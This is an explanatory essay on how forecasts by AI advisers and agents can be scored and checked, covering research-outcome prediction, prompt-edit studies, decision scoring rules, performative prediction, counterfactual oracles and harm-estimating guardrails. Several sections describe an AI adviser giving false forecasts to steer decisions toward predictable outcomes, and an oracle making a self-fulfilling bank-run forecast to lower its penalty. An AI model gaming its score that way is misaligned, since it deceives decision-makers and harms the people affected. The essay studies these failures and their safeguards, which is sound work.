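Machine-learning experiments are often cheap enough to run every idea an AI proposes, which removes much of the selection problem. The first large test still relied on published work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from conference papers had scored better. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up older papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it got 29 right, while panels of five experts got 22.

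Models without this training seem to do better than guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better because they were correct on about half the pairs. The researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and marked the pair wrong if the two answers conflicted. A model that answered at random would therefore be correct on only a quarter of the pairs.

New papers usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar robustness for much smaller models.

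*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an AI on its own proposals. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and for the other half to be plausible but worsen it. The models then carried out every change. Five models, including those three, predicted the new score from each change and its code. The table gives score changes in standard deviations for each task. Its last column can be calculated from the two before it, because the two slopes multiply to R².

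| Model | Direction correct | R² | Rise in prediction per 1-point rise in result | Rise in result per 1-point rise in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All the models underestimate large changes, as Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column, but so would any sensible forecaster with incomplete knowledge. Suppose one of two ideas will gain 2 points and the other nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. The best forecast for each is 1 point, which is too low for the idea that works.

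Someone deciding whether to run an experiment knows the prediction but not the result, so the last column applies to them. When Opus 5.5 predicts that one idea will gain one point more than another, the actual difference will average about 0.8 points, so for this purpose its predicted differences are slightly too large.

Models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. On average, a model was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about its own proposals than the other models were (interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is reassuring, but each prediction was made in a separate prompt and had no consequences. The experiments were also small, with runs of at most 15 minutes, and each idea was tested only once, so some of the apparent error is due to chance.

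### When there is no result to compare with

Some studies use language models to predict the results of alternatives that nobody tried. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024; published online in 2026) used GPT-3.5 to predict how loans would have turned out at different interest rates. One borrower had repaid a loan at 14.99% in 36 months. A statistical model predicted that he would have repaid it in 8 months at 13.08%. Given both pieces of information, GPT-3.5 predicted 22 months.

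Across the whole sample, the two models agreed on 53.8% of loans. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because GPT-3.5 had the other model's answer in its prompt and could copy it. Disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Agreement between two models that had not seen each other's answers would be better evidence, though they could still share a mistake.

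Yang gives two further reasons for trusting GPT-3.5. It predicted a default rate of 9.65% under the new interest rates, which is closer than the statistical model's 6.22% to the actual 12.34% under the old ones. Its predictions also mostly obeyed two rules: a loan that defaulted would also default at a higher interest rate, and a loan that was repaid would also be repaid at a lower one. But a forecaster who said that every loan would turn out exactly as before would match the 12.34% and never break either rule. A lender could measure average effects by setting some interest rates at random.

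*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests six language models on questions that no experiment could answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 judges whether each answer sticks to the premise, covers the important mechanisms and states the causal links in its story. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. The score can help identify muddled explanations, but even a high one doesn't show that an explanation is true. The researchers say that their measure of causal links is not a full judgement of real-world correctness. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also come from the same company, which may have helped GPT-5.5.

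### Re-running the model

An evaluator can run an experiment to answer one kind of "what if" question about an AI: how it would have responded to a different prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds a large test from such questions.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading input names had caused the error, since Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 attempts when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

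The researchers automated this process:

1. The target model answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. A second model looks for surprising behaviour.
3. The second model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and the target answers each version another 30 times.
4. A predictor sees the original exchange and one proposed edit, and gives the probability that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs.

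An edit counts as making a difference if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it changes the rate by at most 15. The researchers dropped edits that fell in between. Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so the difference between two batches can easily be off by 13 points. They also dropped edits that changed several things at once and behaviour with no clear cause, so ordinary edits are probably harder to predict.

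Karvonen and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. With Gemma as the target, three leading models scored between 0.79 and 0.82 from the text alone. The researchers then gave them three tools for interpreting the target's internal activity. None of the tools helped, and one lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.79 to 0.65. The edited feature and the behaviour often both appeared in the tools' output, but almost never with a claim that one caused the other.

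The researchers also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the results of earlier edits. Each learned to predict its own behaviour and, separately, the other's. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. An earlier study of the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question isn't settled. For now, an evaluator has little reason to trust an AI's account of why it gave an answer more than a good outside model's.

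She also has little need to rely on either when she can run the edit herself. Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting these results is not useful in itself. They hope that a method that does well here will also be more reliable on questions no edit can answer, such as whether a model had silently realised that it was being tested, but nobody has shown that it will.

Each run of Gemma involves new random choices, so 30 runs with the new names show how often it makes the mistake, but not what it would have written with those names on one particular occasion. The claims in this test are therefore interventional predictions, even though the researchers call the edits counterfactual experiments.

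An evaluator could use the same method on a medical adviser. Suppose it recommends the new drug for a 70-year-old and reports that it would have recommended the standard drug for a 40-year-old. She can check this by changing the age in the prompt and running the adviser 30 times. She needs access to the same version, and Bickley warns that companies can change or retire models without notice. But re-running the adviser can't show whether the patient would have recovered on the other drug, because she can't return him to his condition before treatment and give him that drug instead.

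## An adviser whose forecasts decide which action is taken

If people follow an AI's advice, its forecasts determine which action they take, and therefore which forecast can be scored. This gives an AI trained to get good scores a reason to influence their choice.

### A false forecast that nobody checks

Suppose a decision-maker can take action A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or action B, which succeeds 10% of the time. An adviser knows both figures. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast, then gives the adviser a Brier score for that action alone.

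| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| False | 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

If the adviser forecasts honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the adviser instead forecasts 5% for A, the decision-maker takes B. The forecast for B is accurate, so the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Since the decision-maker doesn't take A, nobody finds out that the 5% was false.

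An honest forecaster's expected penalty under the Brier score is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero as the result becomes certain. The expected penalty is therefore lower for actions with predictable results, including B, which is very likely to fail.

This can happen without the AI planning a deception. If developers train it by trial and error to lower its penalty, they will reinforce whatever forecasts happen to lead to predictable actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other routes, such as competition in which the models with the best scores survive. An honest mistake would also persist, because an adviser who believed that A succeeds 5% of the time would get the same good score and never learn otherwise.

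In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast for the best action. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the scores unchanged, as with the Brier score. They also found asymmetric rules that do provide this guarantee when there are only two outcomes, although the forecasts for the rejected actions may still be false.

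The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on the result of each possible action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best price, and the market cancels all bets on the others. The problem is separate from the confounding in conditional forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market puts the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

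If the adviser corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two advisers disagree only about an action that nobody will ever take, any given set of forecasts would earn both the same expected score. The same set is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

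A small chance isn't enough by itself. If the decision-maker took the action with the lower forecast 1% of the time, the false forecasts would still have an expected penalty of about 0.09, against 0.24 for the honest ones. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the score by the chance that the action had of being taken, the same correction that importance sampling uses. The chance then cancels out, and each forecast counts as if the decision-maker had taken both actions:

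honest: 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33

false: 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63.

The 0.54 is the expected penalty for forecasting 5% when A succeeds 60% of the time. The adviser now does best by forecasting honestly. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

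The first drawback is that some scores become very large. The table shows an honest adviser's scores when B has a 1% chance of being chosen.

| Result | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 59.4% | 0.16 |
| A fails | 39.6% | 0.36 |
| B fails | 0.9% | 1 |
| B succeeds | 0.1% | 81 |

About a quarter of the honest adviser's expected penalty comes from an event that happens once in a thousand decisions. A dishonest adviser can also be lucky for a long time. Over 100 decisions, there is a 37% chance that the decision-maker never takes A after the false forecast, in which case the dishonest adviser will seem better than an honest one.

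The second drawback is that the decision-maker sometimes takes an action she expects to be worse. Here her success rate falls only from 60% to 59.5%. A website might accept that, but a hospital would not give one patient in a hundred a treatment that fails nine times in ten just to test its adviser. Choosing the worse action less often would harm fewer patients, but the scores would become even larger and rarer. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad enough action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices.

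This problem doesn't arise when the action doesn't influence the event that matters. A company deciding whether to insure a shipment against storms will learn either way whether there was a storm, so it can work out what each choice would have cost. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that in such cases an evaluator can score a recommendation whether or not anyone follows it. This doesn't work for recommending a drug, because the patient's recovery depends on which drug the doctor gives.

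### Paying the adviser for success

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that a decision-maker who always follows the adviser's recommendation can reward an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of how valuable its result will be on average, but no other details about the result. If she also rewarded accuracy about how much the result might vary, for example, the adviser would have a reason to recommend actions with predictable results.

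They also prove that every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. Suppose the decision-maker offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended action succeeds. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who thinks A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance would buy 60 shares if he recommended A. They would cost him $18.30 and be worth $36 on average. If he recommended B, he would buy only 10 shares for 55 cents, worth $1 on average. He does best by recommending A, and the number of shares he buys reveals his forecast for it.

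When the outcome is either success or failure, the decision-maker could get the same effect by keeping the Brier score and subtracting 1 from the penalty after each success. The expected penalty would be −0.36 for A and −0.01 for B. This rule isn't symmetric, so it doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's result.

This solves the problem of choosing A, but the forecast for B still gets no score. The adviser could say that B succeeds 0% or 59% of the time, so a decision-maker couldn't use the forecasts to judge reliably how much better A is. The method also requires her to put a value on every possible outcome, which Hudson points out is often difficult. An AI with a stake in the measured result might also gain from influencing the measurement, not only from giving good advice.

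### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and scoring each by how much more accurately than the others it forecast the outcome of the action taken. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action.

Suppose two advisers both know that the true chances are 60% for A and 10% for B. If one forecasts 5% for A and the other 60%, the decision-maker still takes A, and the first adviser loses, with an expected penalty of 0.54 against 0.24. If one forecasts 70% for B and the other 10%, the decision-maker takes B, and the first adviser loses by 0.45 to 0.09. An adviser gains nothing by steering her towards a more predictable action, because that makes forecasting easier for both. If both understated A's chance, either could win by forecasting it truthfully.

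Hudson's main proof assumes that every adviser knows the true chances. As with the pandemic forecasters, competition can't reveal an error that every adviser shares. If two copies of a model both wrongly estimated A's chance of success at 5%, they would tie, and the decision-maker would keep taking B.

The decision-maker might also want to know whether the adviser understands the problem better than she does. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives nobody tries. If both sides choose what they think best, the records can't show whether following the opposition would have been better. If both sides care only about winning the comparison and choose at the same time, a suitable scoring system can identify the better-informed side. In general, no such system works if one side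 can react to the other's choice.

The comparison also limits how good the decisions can be. When there are two options, no scoring system of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and tossing a coin would already secure half. Doctors who competed with an AI under such a system would have to care more about their patients than about winning, but the proof that the system works assumes that they don't.

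### Forecasts that change what they predict

In these examples, a forecast affects the result only by changing which action people take. A forecast can also change the result directly, which researchers call performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI forecasts p, the chance of a run becomes

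f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts of a run, called fixed points, are accurate once people have read them: 10%, 60% and 90%. None of them gets the best expected Brier score. A forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09, while a forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest possible. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore forecast 100%, making a run almost certain.

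Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also find that some training methods, such as repeatedly retraining the AI on the results of its last forecasts, do lead to fixed points. But the fixed point reached may not be a good one. In the bank example, retraining would settle at 10% if the first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above.

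In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suggest scoring an AI only when nobody reads its answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers a question, and a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the result and scores the hidden answer against it. If people read the answer, the AI receives no reward, so it can't improve its score by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

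In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the profits accurately when its forecasts were hidden, but not when people read them. For example, if a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

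Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking such an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The decision-maker choosing between A and B could toss a coin whenever the forecasts are randomly hidden. The forecasts can't influence the coin, so honest forecasts get the best expected score without any division, and no penalty can exceed 1. If 1% of the forecasts are hidden, her success rate falls only to 59.75%. But a hospital without its adviser would normally give the usual treatment instead of tossing a coin, and then only the forecast for that treatment would be scored.

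### Estimating harm before acting

Some researchers want an AI to estimate how much harm an action might do before anyone carries it out. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its central part is a Predictor, which estimates how likely events are and is designed to have no goals of its own.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the Predictor could supervise another AI that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the security flaw, interrupts an essential service or introduces a new flaw. Other software would compare these estimates with fixed limits before allowing the patch.

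The developers would not reward the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, an approach they call consequence-invariant training. This addresses the cause of the problem with A and B, because an adviser whose training score doesn't depend on which action people take gains nothing by forecasting 5% for A. But it only removes a reason for dishonesty, so a Predictor with no information about A could still be badly wrong about it.

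*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a formal version of the guardrail. Let p be the predicted chance of harm if the system gives an output and p₀ the chance if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the output if

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the developers choose. If α is 2, the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.4 or more. It would block an action that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but allow one that raises it from 10% to 40%. That may be sensible if the harm is a catastrophe that should almost never be likely, but a hospital would need a different rule. The paper acknowledges that cases where doing nothing is itself risky need separate analysis.

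The paper's theorems put an upper bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that causes dangerous increases in risk despite the guardrail. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, says the argument rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover isolated mistakes that don't come from such goals, so someone would still have to check the harm estimates.

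An earlier approach, described in a summary by the Quebec AI institute Mila, accounts for the Predictor's uncertainty by looking for pessimistic but plausible explanations of the evidence. Suppose one explanation has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 1% risk of harm, while another has a 10% chance and implies a 50% risk. The average risk is about 6%, but a cautious guardrail would use the 50% figure. This protects people if the second explanation is right, but if neither is right, the true risk could be above 50%.

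### Checking forecasts for actions that the guardrail refuses

Suppose a guardrail reviews 10,000 actions. It allows 9,500, with an average forecast risk of 0.1%, and refuses 500, with an average forecast risk of 30%. If about ten of the allowed actions cause harm, the forecasts for the allowed actions look accurate. But the records would be the same whether the refused actions would have caused harm 150 times, 500 times or never. An evaluator can therefore discover dangerous actions that the guardrail wrongly allowed, but not harmless ones that it wrongly refused.

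Scoring only the allowed actions would also reward exaggerating the risk. Suppose the limit is a 25% risk of harm and an action's true risk is 20%. An honest forecast of 20% allows the action and has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while a forecast of 30% blocks the action and avoids any penalty.

The evaluator could pick a few refused actions at random and allow them. If each action has a 30% risk of harm, the chance that 20 of them would all turn out harmless is less than 0.1%, so even a small sample can reveal a large exaggeration. But if the forecasts are right, the test will do harm about six times. That might be acceptable if a web page goes down for a minute, but not if the harm is a large-scale disaster. A rare disaster would also need a much larger sample. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would have to allow about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing even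 one disaster.

A safer option is to carry out refused actions in a copy of the system. Engineers can install a refused patch on a test server and see whether the server crashes, although the copy may lack the real users and attackers who would expose other problems. The evaluator can also give the guardrail harmless actions that look dangerous, much as researchers use negative controls, and check how often it refuses them.

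Allowed actions whose forecast risk was closest to the limit also provide evidence. If actions with a forecast risk of 20–25% cause harm about 22% of the time, that is some reason to believe a forecast of 27%, but much less reason to believe one of 90%.

These checks are harder to interpret if the guardrail is deliberately pessimistic. Its forecasts should then be higher than the observed rate of harm, so it wouldn't necessarily be faulty if most of the actions it refused were harmless. The checks are weakest for a new kind of action that might cause a disaster, because nobody can safely try it, an accurate copy may not exist, and there are no similar allowed actions to learn from.

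### Agents that forecast their own success

AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, and researchers have begun to test whether the agents can predict how well they will do. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident at every stage, and some predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. An agent that always forecast 77% and succeeded 22% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

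Forecasts that agents made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though the agents knew less beforehand. The difference was not always statistically significant. Forecasts were best calibrated when the prompt told agents to look for bugs.

This overconfidence is easier to discover than the adviser's false forecast for A, because it leads people to try the action. Suppose an engineer has a 60% chance of fixing a fault herself, but lets an agent try because it forecasts a 77% chance that it will succeed. If the agent succeeds only 22% of the time, she will soon notice. When a forecast understates an action's chances, people may never try the action and so never discover the error.

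In the 2026 paper *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, an agent states at every step how confident it is that the whole task will eventually succeed. The paper scores these forecasts against the final result because there is often more than one correct next step.

According to the paper, combining scores from different tasks can also make an agent's foresight look better than it is. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. An agent that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones, and so forecasts 90% or 10%, would have a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Yet it could not predict which attempts at a hard task would fail. Even a forecast that could identify those attempts would not show whether a different step would have worked better.

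To choose between actions, an agent has to predict the consequences of each one. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains a single model to propose actions, predict what it would see after each one and compare several plans before acting. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents with a simulation tool tended not to use it, even when simulating the consequences of their actions improved their predictions.

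When an agent carries out a plan, an evaluator can compare the predicted result with the actual one. The evaluator can check the predictions for the rejected plans only if they can return the system to its earlier state and try those plans too, as Bansal and colleagues did with machine-learning programs.
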